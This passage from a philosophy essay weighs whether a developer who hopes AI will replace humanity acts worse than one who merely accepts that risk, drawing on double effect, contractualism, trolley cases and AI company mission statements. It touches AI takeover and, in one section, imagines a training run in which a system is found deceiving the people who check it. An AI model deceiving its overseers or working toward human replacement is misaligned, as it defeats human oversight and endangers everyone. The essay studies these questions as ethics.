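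Much of the conviction that he may not fire disappears. The people in the boat would want him to fire, and the woman is in no more danger from him than from the harbour master. Even if a version of double effect counted an intended death a hundred times as heavily as a foreseen one, the expected harm would be equivalent to one death, against five lives saved. Only a strict version forbids the shot. Some readers will still think he acts wrongly, as about half of Markoč's second group thought the punitive bomber did. If Quinn is right that people have stronger rights against intended harm, those readers can also say whom he wrongs. But the near-unanimous judgment about the man on the roof came largely from a risk that served no purpose.

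If the cures from a successionist's system justify its risks, and he could not make it safer without losing those cures, he is like the assassin at the cannon. If he left out a safeguard to make replacement more likely, he would be like the man on the roof, and Scanlon could condemn him as readily as any defender of double effect.

### Intending, hoping and accepting

The assassin at the cannon expects to fail, but he fires in order to kill the woman. Double effect requires only that he act with this aim, however unlikely her death is. Some people would hesitate to say that he intends to kill her, just as it would sound strange for someone buying a lottery ticket to say she intends to win. But she still buys the ticket in order to win. If people could intend only what they expected to achieve, a terrible shot could never intend to kill anyone from a distance.

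Hoping for an effect is different from aiming at it. A driver on an urgent errand may know that his enemy lives along the route and hope that she steps in front of the car. If he takes that route only because it is the fastest, and drives as carefully as he would anywhere else, he isn't aiming to hit her. A person can also accept an outcome without hoping for it, as the reluctant risk-taker does.

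A rough test for separating these attitudes is to imagine telling each person that the harm can't happen. If the assassin learned that the cannon would not hurt the woman, he would lose his reason for firing. The driver who hates his enemy would be disappointed but would still make the trip. If both developers learned that the system could not replace anyone, the successionist would lose his reason to build it, while the reluctant risk-taker would be relieved. The test can fail when someone has two reasons and either would be enough. A developer who wants both to replace people and to make a fortune might keep building for the fortune alone, although he has been acting for both reasons.

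A developer might welcome a world run by machines but go to work for the salary and the interesting problems. He doesn't intend humanity's replacement, so double effect doesn't count it as an intended harm. Even a developer who openly longed for humanity's end would meet the condition about intention, as long as that longing was not one of his reasons for building the system.

This will seem too lenient to many of the people he endangers. They may dislike his wishes as much as the successionist's, and his system is equally dangerous. A defender of double effect can answer that a wish that doesn't guide an action is not part of it. This developer would also still have to meet the proportionality condition, and a salary justifies very little risk to other people.

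### What to tell the people at risk

Contractualists disagree about what each person affected by an act may object to when the act only risks harm. On an *ex ante* view, people may object to the prospects they have before anyone acts. On an *ex post* view, they may object to the harm someone ends up suffering.

Rüger explains the difference with an example from Johann Frick, who defends an ex ante view. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. A safe vaccine would save them all but leave each with one paralysed leg. A risky vaccine would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. With the risky vaccine, about a thousand children would die from the virus, and nobody can know which. An ex post contractualist compares the complaint of a child who dies with that of a child who can't use one leg, and chooses the safe vaccine.

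Frick considers the children one at a time. If full health is worth 10 to a child and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to her in expectation. If we cared only about her, we would choose it, and the same goes for every other child. Whatever happens afterwards, we can tell each child that we did what was in her best interest at the time. Rüger notes that Scanlon has given up his earlier ex post view, crediting Frick's work.

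Frick thinks a vaccine would be harder to justify if we knew the names of the thousand children for whom it would fail. Those children would have no chance, and could object as strongly as anyone facing certain death. Rüger asks what happens if we test the children, find that a thousand have a gene that makes the vaccine useless, and then lose the records. Every child has a 0.1% risk again, so Frick's view would permit the vaccine. Rüger can't see why losing the records should make the vaccine easier to justify.

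In another of Rüger's cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots the one hostage whose box isn't bulletproof or shoots at the other 25, who would survive with scars that reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you know that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists say you must save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one, each hostage has an expected well-being of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante view then tells you to let one hostage die. Rüger thinks that making the boxes opaque shouldn't change what you ought to do.

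*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the general problem. If contractualists consider actual outcomes, most public policy becomes hard to justify, because a policy that affects enough people will seriously harm someone. If they consider only expectations, it is unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis.

Replacement would kill or disempower people together, whereas the vaccine leaves a few unlucky people with a complaint while everyone else benefits. We can also be practically sure that the risky vaccine will kill some child, but there is a 90% chance that nobody will suffer replacement from the developers' system. An ex post contractualist therefore has to allow for the probability that there will be any victims at all, which brings her answer closer to Frick's.

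People still differ in what they stand to gain or lose. Suppose the system offers a dying patient a cure that would let him live ten years instead of six months, but offers nothing to a healthy child with seventy years ahead of her. At a 10% risk of everyone's death, the patient gains eight and a half years of expected life and the child loses seven. If we measured their complaints only by expected years of life, his would be stronger unless the risk exceeded about 12%. This leaves out any difference between killing the child and failing to save the patient. If that difference matters, the patient's gain may not justify what the developer does to the child.

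Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes that people's complaints should depend on the objective risk they face, not on what anyone knows. This could make a large difference for AI, because the system's design may already settle whether it will turn against people, in which case the 10% measures only the developers' ignorance. If the system is dangerous, people would seem to have an almost undiminished complaint against its release, although nobody could yet tell them so.

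None of these ways of measuring complaints includes the developer's aim, but it might matter under Rahul Kumar's contractualism. According to *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, Kumar holds that one person wrongs another by failing to treat her as someone he owes a justification. A successionist who sees human beings as mere obstacles may wrong them in this way. But a successionist could also publish his evidence and answer every objection, while a reluctant risk-taker who dreads extinction could tell the public nothing. So even on Kumar's view, the person with the worse aim isn't always the one who wrongs others in this way.

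### A driver who risks his own life

The assassin and the driver in a hurry put other people at risk, whereas a developer who builds a system that might kill everyone also risks her own life. Häggström (2025) gives an example of this kind of shared risk in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. You are in a taxi with your two closest family members when a canal bridge begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

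You would refuse, even though a crash would kill the driver too. If you have forty years left, a 1% chance of death shortens your expected life by nearly five months, and he is offering to save you five minutes. Your answer would be the same if he secretly hoped to crash, unless you suspected that this would make him drive worse.

Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, then still unreleased. He notes three differences, and thinks each gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. Far more is at stake, since the system could do much good but could also kill eight billion people. The driver also asks his passengers, while Altman has asked almost nobody.

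He is plainly right about permission. The difference in stakes is less clear, because the benefits grow as well as the harms. Saving five minutes could never justify a 1% chance of death, but a cure for a fatal disease might, at least for someone who has the disease.

Sharing the risk does change the comparison in some ways. The developer accepts the same danger she imposes on others, so she isn't saving herself by endangering them. But her willingness to risk her own life doesn't give her permission to risk anyone else's, and she may gain much more than they do if the gamble succeeds. The successionist also shares the risk, so if that were enough to excuse the developer, it would excuse the successionist too.

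Sharing the risk does not ensure caution either. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger gambles with AI than humanity as a whole should. Passengers can normally expect a taxi driver to avoid a crash because he wants to live, but a developer may see the dangerous system as her best chance of living much longer.

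Häggström also discusses how much risk would be acceptable if anyone could estimate it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and sets his own at 2%. Häggström says only that his own is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double digits. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that number seriously but doesn't think it settles the matter, because philosophers still dispute whether we can simply multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* mentions extinction as a case where this method may give small probabilities too much weight.

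He also warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every new model carried a 2% risk of human extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Developers can't reply that each person's claim is separate, as Aboodi, Borer and Enoch say about the skiers. The same people bear the risk every time, so each of them can object to the whole series.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

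Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people alive today may have good reason to accept a large risk of extinction. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else alive today will die within decades unless medicine changes dramatically.

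His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of forty years left. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance of immediate universal death is *x*, launching increases average life expectancy when

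(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only twenty years, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom knows that most people wouldn't accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, so some of his models give each extra year less value as a life gets longer. With the rate of decline he takes from health economics, the limit in the simple model would fall only to about 93%. In his models that allow a delay while safety research reduces the risk, the best delay is usually a few years at most, though it can be much longer if the initial risk is very high. He favours developing the capability quickly and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment.

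On Bostrom's assumptions, Frick's argument about one child at a time would support enormous risks. If someone has sixty years left, launching superintelligence with a 90% chance of killing her would raise her expected remaining years to 140. If everyone's prospects improved like this, we could tell each person that launching was in her interest, even though it would have a 90% chance of killing them all. A contractualist who finds this unacceptable could deny that expected years measure what people have reason to want, or give up the principle that we should always do what improves everyone's prospects.

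In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation ignores future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work made them central. He also objects that it replaces people's actual preferences with a concern for long and pleasant lives. He suspects that most people, if asked what chance of being killed in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, would not accept even 1%. He adds that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population, though not of everyone, since giving each person a veto would amount to a ban.

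Bostrom answers part of this. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he wrote that he would not argue that it is correct to consider only existing people. He told another critic there that governments usually consider even fewer interests, since they give little weight to foreigners or to people not yet conceived. That may explain why the calculation is relevant to politics, but it doesn't answer the objection about consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation. If a surgeon operated on a whole town because the average resident would live longer, the residents who never agreed could complain even if the average was right.

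The surgery comparison also depends on whether a safer operation is available. If a two-year pause would remove most of the danger and preserve most of the benefits, a developer who launched immediately would be adding an unnecessary risk, like the assassin who could have scared the crows by firing at the sky. This would count against both a reluctant risk-taker who hurried because of a competitor and a successionist who hurried because he feared the pause would work.

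Häggström says explicitly that Bostrom has not joined those who want AI to replace humanity. Bostrom's calculation counts longer and better lives for people as benefits, and replacement only as a loss. Scanlon could therefore allow either developer to cite these benefits, even though the successionist would be disappointed if everyone survived to enjoy them.

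## A friend who conceals his plans: aims that others rely on

In his half of Scanlon and Dancy, Scanlon accepts that aims can sometimes affect permissibility. He says that when people have good reason to care about the intentions of someone they deal with, those intentions can make it wrong for him to act in a certain way. Both of his examples are conversations between friends, but they also bear on AI companies, because a developer rarely works alone. A successionist needs engineers, money, customers and official permission, and he may get all of these from people who think he is trying to benefit humanity.

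### The rival and the comic novel

You tell a close friend that you plan to run for office and describe your strategy. She intends to run for the same post. Scanlon thinks it would be wrong for her to let the conversation continue.

In Scanlon's other example, you are distraught about your personal life and tell your troubles to a friend who seems sympathetic. He actually finds you and your troubles ludicrous, and while he listens he is working out how to turn them into a comic novel. Scanlon thinks you may have something to complain about even if your friend never writes the novel.

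In Scanlon's view, the most basic fault in these conversations is that your friend lets you go on doing something you wouldn't agree to do if you understood the situation. This is more basic than the ambition or the novel. As you both know, you are talking freely only because you make an assumption about your friend, and your friend knows the assumption is false. Scanlon adds two qualifications about the novelist: you must not already be presuming too much by asking him to listen, and he must be able to avoid it easily, so a stranger trapped beside you on a long flight would owe you less.

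If Scanlon is right, the wrong and the aim can each occur without the other. Suppose your friend has no wish to run, but she is married to your opponent and tells him everything. You would have much the same complaint. But if you explain your strategy in a public speech, your rival does nothing wrong by taking notes to use against you.

She could also keep her ambition and avoid wronging you by telling you at the start that she is running too. Under the doctrine of double effect, by contrast, someone who acts in order to cause harm can't make the act permissible by confessing the aim.

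Scanlon returns to such cases in *Moral Dimensions*, and Lillehammer illustrates them with a wealthy relative. Someone might pretend to care about the relative's health to benefit from his will. Or the relative might be generous only because he assumes the other person cares about him. Scanlon says the aim matters "derivatively" in both cases, because of a more basic requirement not to mislead people about our intentions or take advantage of their mistakes about them.

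### Promising to act with a good intention

McMahan mentions a special case, which he calls contrived, in which someone promises to act only with a certain intention. Suppose a man promises his sister that he will invite their estranged father to her wedding only in order to make peace. If he then sends the invitation to embarrass their father in front of the guests, he breaks his promise, even though the invitation is the same. The rival could put things right by speaking up, but the brother would still be bound if he told his sister that he had changed his mind, because only she can release him from his promise.

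People can keep such promises even if, as Scanlon holds, they can't choose what to see as a reason. The brother can always keep his by not sending the invitation. Likewise, a developer who has promised to work on a system only for people's benefit, and finds that he now wants it to replace them, can resign.

The intention matters here because the brother made a promise about it. Opponents of double effect can therefore accept the example without accepting that a bad aim makes an act wrong when nobody has made a promise.

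### What patients expect of a hospital

Scanlon considers whether a similar understanding could explain why hospital staff may not withhold a patient's medicine to obtain his organs. Patients let the staff handle and even cut into their bodies because they expect the staff to use approved methods with the aim of improving their health. They know that the hospital has other patients, so they may have to wait for an operating room or go without a scarce drug. But they expect that nobody will aim to make them worse without their permission, even if other patients would benefit.

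On this account, the staff violate the understanding on which the patient put himself in their care. Their intention matters only because the understanding includes it. Scanlon then doubts that the understanding has to include intention. We could instead describe what patients expect as duties to treat them as well as contemporary standards and other patients' needs allow, and not to count others' gain from a patient's decline as a reason to let him decline. A doctor who withheld the medicine for the sake of the organs would violate these duties, whatever her intention.

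These two descriptions imply different verdicts on a doctor who gives a patient exactly the right treatment, but does so because she hopes it will kill him. She has violated no expectation if patients rely on the staff only to perform certain duties, but she has violated one if they also rely on the staff to be trying to help. Most patients would say that they would never have let her treat them had they known her aim, which suggests that they rely on more than her conduct. The successionist in the matched pair is like this doctor, because he takes the same precautions as the reluctant risk-taker but has a different aim. So it matters whether the people who help him rely on his aim or only on his precautions.

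### Engineers, investors and regulators

AI companies publicize their aims. OpenAI (2026) says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and its preliminary prospectus gives its purpose as developing advanced AI "for the benefit of humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The founders write in a letter to prospective shareholders, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, that they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

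Suppose a successionist runs research at a company with a mission like these and tells nobody what he wants. An engineer turned down a better-paid job because she believed in the mission. She brings him her best ideas, and he knows that she would leave if she learned what he hoped to do with them. She is in much the same position as the candidate who describes her strategy to a rival. She would have a complaint even if he took every precaution that the reluctant risk-taker would take, because he is using her work for a purpose she would refuse to serve.

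Giving the mission a private meaning doesn't excuse him. Under Bostrom's broad definition of humanity, he could count intelligent machines as part of humanity and so sincerely say that he wants to benefit it. But he knows that the engineer takes "humanity" to mean people.

Other people rely on the research director's aim to different degrees. An investor who only wants a return may not care why he comes to work, although the investor would presumably care about a plan that left no shareholders. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a cover letter relies on it to write a good letter. If five of the directors sat on the board on the understanding that all seven wanted to benefit people, the two who voted for the training run because they hoped for replacement would be deceiving them.

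Regulators may rely on a company's purpose when they decide whether to let it restructure. In October 2025, OpenAI reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that let it become a more traditional for-profit company. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* explains that OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, which must consider society's interests as well as its shareholders', though its board decides how to weigh them. An official who approved such an arrangement because the company's leaders assured her of their good intentions would have grounds to complain if one of them secretly wanted humanity to die out. She would also have been unwise to rely on assurances she couldn't check.

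A company can protect people from this kind of deception by imposing duties that apply whatever its leaders want. A trust will elect most of Anthropic's board through a special class of shares. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions if someone not bound by its mission gained control of those shares. This resembles Scanlon's second description of the hospital, in which patients rely on duties rather than anyone's intentions. But such duties would not protect the engineer from a successionist who fulfilled them perfectly.

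Scanlon can therefore condemn some successionists even though his argument about benefits would permit them to build, such as the one whose system carries only a 0.1% risk. If this successionist can build the system only by letting his engineers keep relying on a false assumption, he may not build it that way. Double effect also condemns him, and would do so even if he built the system alone with his own money, in which case Scanlon's objection would no longer apply.

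The successionist might reply that lives matter more than candour. Promises have exceptions, and the duty not to exploit someone's mistake presumably does too. If nobody else could produce the cures, and his staff would leave if they knew the truth, perhaps he could justify his silence to them. But normally a colleague who didn't share his aim could take over, and the patients would get the same cures without anyone deceiving the engineers.

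### The open successionist and the secretive risk-taker

Suppose the successionist announces his aim, as a few public advocates of replacement have come close to doing. He puts it in the job advertisements, tells investors and regulators, and publishes the 10% estimate. Some people refuse to work with him, but others join because they agree with him or like the salary. He misleads none of them, so they can't complain as the confiding friend can.

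The reluctant risk-taker tells her staff and the regulator that the chance of replacement is 1%, although she knows that it is 10%. She lies because she wants the cures and fears that they would stop the project. Her engineers work on a system that many of them would have refused to work on if they had known the real risk, and the regulator approves it on the basis of her figure. She wrongs them in the same way that the rival wrongs you. Her hope that nobody will be hurt doesn't change that, and may even tempt her to lie.

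Deceiving an official about the risk is arguably worse than a successionist's silence about his aim. If the successionist reports the risk honestly, the official can still decide whether the benefits justify it. A false risk figure prevents her from deciding properly, and everyone she is supposed to protect may suffer as a result.

People can also work under a false assumption when nobody has a bad aim. According to Mint, OpenAI's 2023 mission statement referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity", and a later version left out "safely". The scholar who noticed the change in a tax form thought it had gone largely unreported. An engineer who joined because of the older wording and missed the change might have a complaint if her managers knew she was relying on that wording, however much they wanted to benefit people.

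A company can disclose a risk in a way that makes it easy to ignore. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This does disclose the risk, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger quite a lot. On Scanlon's account, what matters is whether investors go ahead because of a mistake that the company knows about and doesn't correct. The word "could" doesn't tell them whether the chance is 1% or 10%, but a company that has no reliable figure can't give them one. The reluctant risk-taker has a figure, so she can't use this excuse.

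A successionist who is open about his aim may still act wrongly. Lillehammer's speaker humiliates you in front of your friends without deceiving anyone. Lillehammer also imagines someone who asks to see your papers only because he enjoys showing his power. Asking for papers may not be wrong in general, but Lillehammer thinks you could sensibly call this request wrong, partly because of the reason for it. An open successionist might similarly insult people by telling them that he is working to be rid of them.

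Scanlon accepts that racial discrimination can be wrong partly because it expresses the view that its victims are inferior. But he thinks it is crucial that this attitude is widespread, because its victims then lose access to important goods and opportunities. Successionists are probably too few to have this effect, though the comparison would be closer if their view spread among the people who run AI companies. Scanlon's explanation doesn't cover Lillehammer's single official, whose request many people would resent even if nobody else behaved like him.

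### People who entered no understanding

Most people have never worked for an AI company, invested in one or regulated one. A farmer who has never heard of the successionist, for example, hasn't confided in him or entrusted herself to his care, and she does nothing for him that she would stop doing if she knew his aim. Scanlon admits that his account of the hospital has the same limit. It explains why the staff wrong a patient who has entrusted himself to their care, but not why a passing driver must help a stranger whose medicine is stuck in a stalled car. The driver would not violate any understanding with the stranger by refusing to help.

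Perhaps a company that says it will benefit all of humanity has made the farmer a promise. Anthropic has told investors that it can't assure them it will achieve its purpose, but this only warns them that it may fail, whereas a successionist in charge of such a company wouldn't be trying to achieve that purpose. Still, a public statement of purpose is much vaguer than the brother's promise to his sister, and the farmer has neither accepted it nor relied on it.

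A better argument applies to people who have heard such statements. Voters who would otherwise demand a ban on a project may tolerate it because they think its developers are trying to help them. A successionist who depends on that tolerance and hides his aim lets them stay mistaken, as the rival does. A reluctant risk-taker does the same if she depends on the public's belief that her system is safe. Millions of people could have a complaint on these grounds, but the farmer and small children would not, and it would be odd if a developer's duty not to endanger a two-year-old depended on whether her parents had read his mission statement.

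Scanlon says that an explanation covering cases outside the hospital would need a more general foundation. His limit on which benefits can justify killing has one, but it applies equally to both developers. Lillehammer replies that Scanlon has not shown that it would be unreasonable to reject a principle on which someone's intention doesn't matter when he treats you in an otherwise permissible way. If rejecting it is reasonable, the farmer could object to the successionist's aim without having relied on him.

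The farmer would need a reason other than her safety, because the reluctant risk-taker exposes her to the same danger. She might object to someone working towards her disappearance, even if she never found out. Many people would, but it is much less clear that their objection could make it wrong to build a system that was otherwise permissible and might cure them. Her stronger complaint is that nobody asked her before putting her life at risk, which applies to both developers.

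## A trolley on a looping track and a developer who can stop

Unlike the farmer, the developer can stop a training run. A run takes weeks or months, and a warning may appear before it ends. That warning would give a developer who dreads replacement a reason to stop that a developer who wants replacement doesn't have. The matched pair leaves out this difference by stipulation, but a variant of the trolley problem helps to show it.

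### A loop in the track

In the ordinary trolley case, a bystander can turn the trolley away from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) thought that the bystander may turn it. She then supposed that the side track loops back to the main one, so that the trolley would reach the five from the other side if nothing stopped it. The man on the side track is heavy enough to stop it. In this case, known as Loop, turning the trolley saves the five only because the trolley hits the man.

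Thomson was examining the idea that we may not use a person merely as a means. As a rough test of whether someone uses a man to save others, she asked whether they could still be saved if he vanished just before the person acted. In the ordinary case the bystander could still save them, but in Loop she couldn't, just as a surgeon who needs a patient's organs couldn't save the others if that patient vanished. Yet Thomson thought the bystander may still turn the trolley in Loop. She admitted that some people felt more uneasy about it, but she couldn't believe that "that extra bit of track" made a major moral difference.

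If she is right, Loop is also a counterexample to double effect, since the bystander seems to intend that the trolley hit the man as a means of saving the five. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy, Scanlon shares Thomson's intuition and treats the case as evidence against explanations that rely on intention. He also mentions a possible reply based on Frances Kamm, who questions whether someone who acts only because the act will have a certain effect must intend that effect. Someone might give a party only because she knows her friends will help her clean up, without giving it in order to make them clean. Perhaps the bystander likewise turns the trolley to get it away from the five, and does so only because she knows the man will stop it from coming back.

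The successionist can't use this defence, since he builds the system to replace humanity. Loop doesn't help him much either, because it concerns harm as a means and he wants harm as an end. Someone who gave up the ban on harmful means because of Loop could still hold that nobody may act in order to be rid of people.

Loop is also a problem for Scanlon's rule against counting what others gain from a person's death, because the five gain from the death of the one. It is one of the cases that led him to concede that the rule may have to be weaker and more complex. His reason for refusing to count replacement as a benefit depends on a rule of this kind. A narrower rule might allow the bystander to turn the trolley in Loop and still exclude replacement, perhaps because the trolley already threatens the five and the bystander only redirects it, but someone would have to work out that rule.

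McMahan avoids the problem by rejecting the intuition, which he says he has never shared. Turning the trolley in Loop seems to him almost the same as pushing a large man in front of it. He suspects that people who see a difference are noticing how much the diagram looks like the ordinary case.

### What people say about the loop

Surveys can show how many people share an intuition that philosophers dispute. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) reports how visitors to a Harvard website judged trolley cases between September 2003 and January 2004. In the ordinary case, 89% said that turning the train was permissible, but only 11% said the same about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Those two figures come from 2,646 people.

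Another 2,612 answers came from two versions of Loop. In one, the man's body stops the train. In the other, a heavy object behind him would stop it anyway, so his death is a side effect. Turning the train was permissible to 56% of respondents in the first version and 72% in the second, so a small majority agreed with Thomson about Loop itself. But approval fell by 17 points from the ordinary case to the loop with the heavy object, and by another 16 when the man's body had to stop the train. The ordinary case and the loop with the heavy object differ in other details too, so the first drop may not be due to the track alone. The second drop is harder to dismiss, because the researchers wrote the two loop versions to differ only in whether the harm was a means.

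These figures compare people who saw different versions first. When the same person judged both in one session, only 5.8% gave different answers. The doctrine comes from Catholic theology, but Catholics were no more likely to judge the cases differently (5.6%) than atheists (7.2%). Hauser and colleagues think that people who saw two such similar stories together felt pressure to answer both the same way. So, an average of twenty weeks later, they wrote to people who had seen only one version and asked about the other. Of the 207 who replied, 33% allowed the harm as a side effect but condemned it as a means. After the researchers excluded this group's blank explanations and those that added facts to the story, only three of the remaining 23 identified any difference between the cases.

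The researchers conclude that people may apply double effect without knowing it. A sceptic could read the same results as showing that the distinction disappears as soon as people compare the cases and look for a reason. The survey can't show which reading is correct, because it measured what people thought and not whether they were right.

Later studies make the effect look smaller. Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, combined 101 studies covering 24,058 participants. They also report four surveys of the two loop cases, by John Mikhail, Hauser's group, Zimmerman, and May himself. The table shows the share of people who thought turning the trolley was permissible.

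| Survey | The man's body stops it | An object behind him would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Mikhail | 48% | 62% |
| Hauser and colleagues | 56% | 72% |
| Zimmerman | 89% | 89% |
| May | 77% | 77% |

In two of the four, it made no difference whether the man was a means. Across all the studies, people judged harm as a means more harshly, but much of the effect depended on personal contact, such as pushing. Where people answered yes or no and nobody touched the victim, the odds of approval were about 2.2 times as high for a side effect as for a means. If 72% approved of the side effect, that ratio would mean that about 54% approved of the means. Feltz and May think this remaining effect is real, and that it probably didn't show up in some studies because they had too few participants.

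A developer never touches the people he endangers, so the strong reaction to pushing the man off the footbridge is a poor guide to how people would judge the developer. These studies also didn't include anyone who wants the victim's death for its own sake. The punitive bomber in Markoč's surveys is closer to the successionist.

Thomson later changed her mind about the ordinary case. According to Oxford University Press's summary of her article "Turning the Trolley", she gives the bystander a third option: turning the trolley onto a track where it will kill him instead. In her view, nobody has to sacrifice his life for five strangers, but if the bystander won't sacrifice his own, he can't decently sacrifice somebody else's, so he may not turn the trolley onto the one. Thomson then argues that he still may not do so when the third option is removed, and that he should let the trolley run on.

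This removes the comparison that made Loop persuasive. If the bystander may not turn the trolley even on the ordinary track, we can't argue that he may turn it in Loop because a little more track can't matter. But this doesn't rescue double effect, which would permit the ordinary turn. Thomson's new reason concerns who bears the burden of a good deed, not the bystander's motive.

### Freeing the man

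In McMahan's variation on Loop, the bystander turns the trolley and then discovers that she can free the man before it reaches him. In the ordinary case she would have to free him, since the five are already safe. In Loop, if she frees him, the trolley will come round and kill the five, because she needs his body to stop it.

McMahan thinks she must free him anyway. Someone who sends a trolley at an innocent person must let him get out of its way if she can, just as someone who pushed a man onto the track must let him climb off. If she refuses, she has both aimed the trolley at him and kept him in its path, and McMahan can't see why that should be permissible if putting him in front of it is not. He adds that if she must free him once she can, it is hardly plausible that she was allowed to aim the trolley at him.

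That last step is the weakest. If she knew in advance that she could free him, and would have to, turning the trolley would be pointless. When nobody can free him, she never has to refuse, and refusing is what looks so bad. Thomson could condemn the refusal without asking about intentions, just as she could condemn the shooting in Altruistic Killer.

But the variant does show that two people who pull the same lever can then have different reasons for what to do next. The bystander in Loop has a reason to hope that the man can't be freed, whereas the bystander in the ordinary case would be glad to find a way to free him.

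### A warning halfway through

Suppose that halfway through the training run, a test suggests that the system has been deceiving the people who check it. Either developer can stop the run. The successionist built the system to bring about the outcome that stopping would prevent, so he has a reason to continue, much as the bystander in Loop has a reason to leave the man where he is. But the successionist has a weaker defense than the bystander, because she would be glad of any other way to save the five, whereas he would be disappointed if his system cured diseases and left everyone alive.

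The reluctant risk-taker has a reason to stop, but stopping may deprive patients of cures, whereas freeing the man in the ordinary case has no such downside. She was willing to accept a 10% risk for those cures yesterday, and she might talk herself into accepting a higher one today, so her hope that nobody will be replaced doesn't guarantee that she will stop.

If either of them continues, that is more than a failure to help. Thomson pointed out in 1985 that some killings take time, and that the killer could intervene before they are complete. In her example, a tired surgeon gives five patients a drug that destroys their organs. If he does nothing and they die, he will have killed them. Even so, he may not cut up a healthy visitor to get them new organs. A developer who lets a dangerous run finish is like the surgeon who does nothing, but she has a much easier remedy because she can stop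 the run without killing anyone, although some patients will go without help.

Scanlon calls the way an aim bears on such later choices its predictive significance. A person's aim is evidence of what she will do, and so of what will happen if she goes ahead. *Intention and Impermissibility* illustrates this with a bombing raid. A missile will do the same damage whoever launches it, but a pilot may have to react to changing circumstances. If he can either do more harm to the enemy's army or kill more civilians, his choice may depend on what he thought the mission was for. In the comments on the piece, a reader asks about couples who have more children to collect the child benefit. The reply is that this sounds blameworthy but permissible, unless people with that motive are likely to bring up their children badly. In an example from Lillehammer, someone who breaks a promise in order to hurt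 you gives you reason to worry about what he will do to you next.

The matched pair can be unmatched to see how large the effect might be. Suppose that both developers start runs with a 10% chance of being dangerous, meaning that the run will lead to replacement unless somebody stops it. The reluctant risk-taker would stop 80% of dangerous runs. The successionist would stop none. Her chance of causing replacement is then

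10% × (1 − 0.8) = 2%,

while his is still 10%. If replacement killed everyone, the expected toll would be 160 million deaths from her run and 800 million from his. To bring her back up to 10%, we would have to give her a system that was dangerous half the time.

If the benefits could justify a risk of 5% but no more, she would be permitted to start and he would not. Scanlon and defenders of double effect could agree about this for different reasons. On Scanlon's view, the successionist's run is wrong because it is five times as dangerous. A run would be just as dangerous, and so just as wrong, if its developer feared replacement but would ignore every warning because a competitor was catching up.

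Warnings can also be false. Suppose that in 1,000 such runs, a warning appears in 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and in 90 of the 900 safe ones. The reluctant risk-taker stops 170 runs. In 90 of them she gives up the benefits unnecessarily, which she may find hard to bear, especially if a rival keeps going. But the chance that a run with a warning is dangerous is 80 in 170, or about 47%. Anyone who continues after a warning risks everyone's life at almost even odds, and we can say that this is wrong without knowing what he hopes for.

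It is less clear whether the successionist's future refusal to stop makes it wrong for him to *start*. He could stop when the warning came, so an adviser who treated his refusal as settled would repeat the mistake that Lippert-Rasmussen found in the advice to the pilot. But a regulator deciding whether to license him should use the 10% figure, because she can't stop the run by resolving on his behalf to be careful.

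The predictive significance of a developer's aim supports the conclusion that real successionists are probably more likely than other developers to act wrongly, because they will ignore warnings, skip tests or launch early. It doesn't establish that a successionist's aim adds nothing to the wrongness of his act when that act carries the same risk as another developer's. A defender of double effect can accept that a bad aim makes later misconduct likely and still insist that the aim is also wrong in itself.

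It does give Scanlon a way to explain why the second conclusion is hard to believe. People may keep imagining that the successionist will ignore the alarms, even after reading that he won't. To check this, suppose that an independent inspector, rather than the developer, can end any run, and will stop 80% of the dangerous ones whoever is in charge. Both developers now carry a 2% risk. Readers who no longer object to the successionist were worried about what he would do. Some will still object, as some still objected to the assassin at the harbour cannon, who had only one shot and no later decision to make.

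### Whether two plans can match

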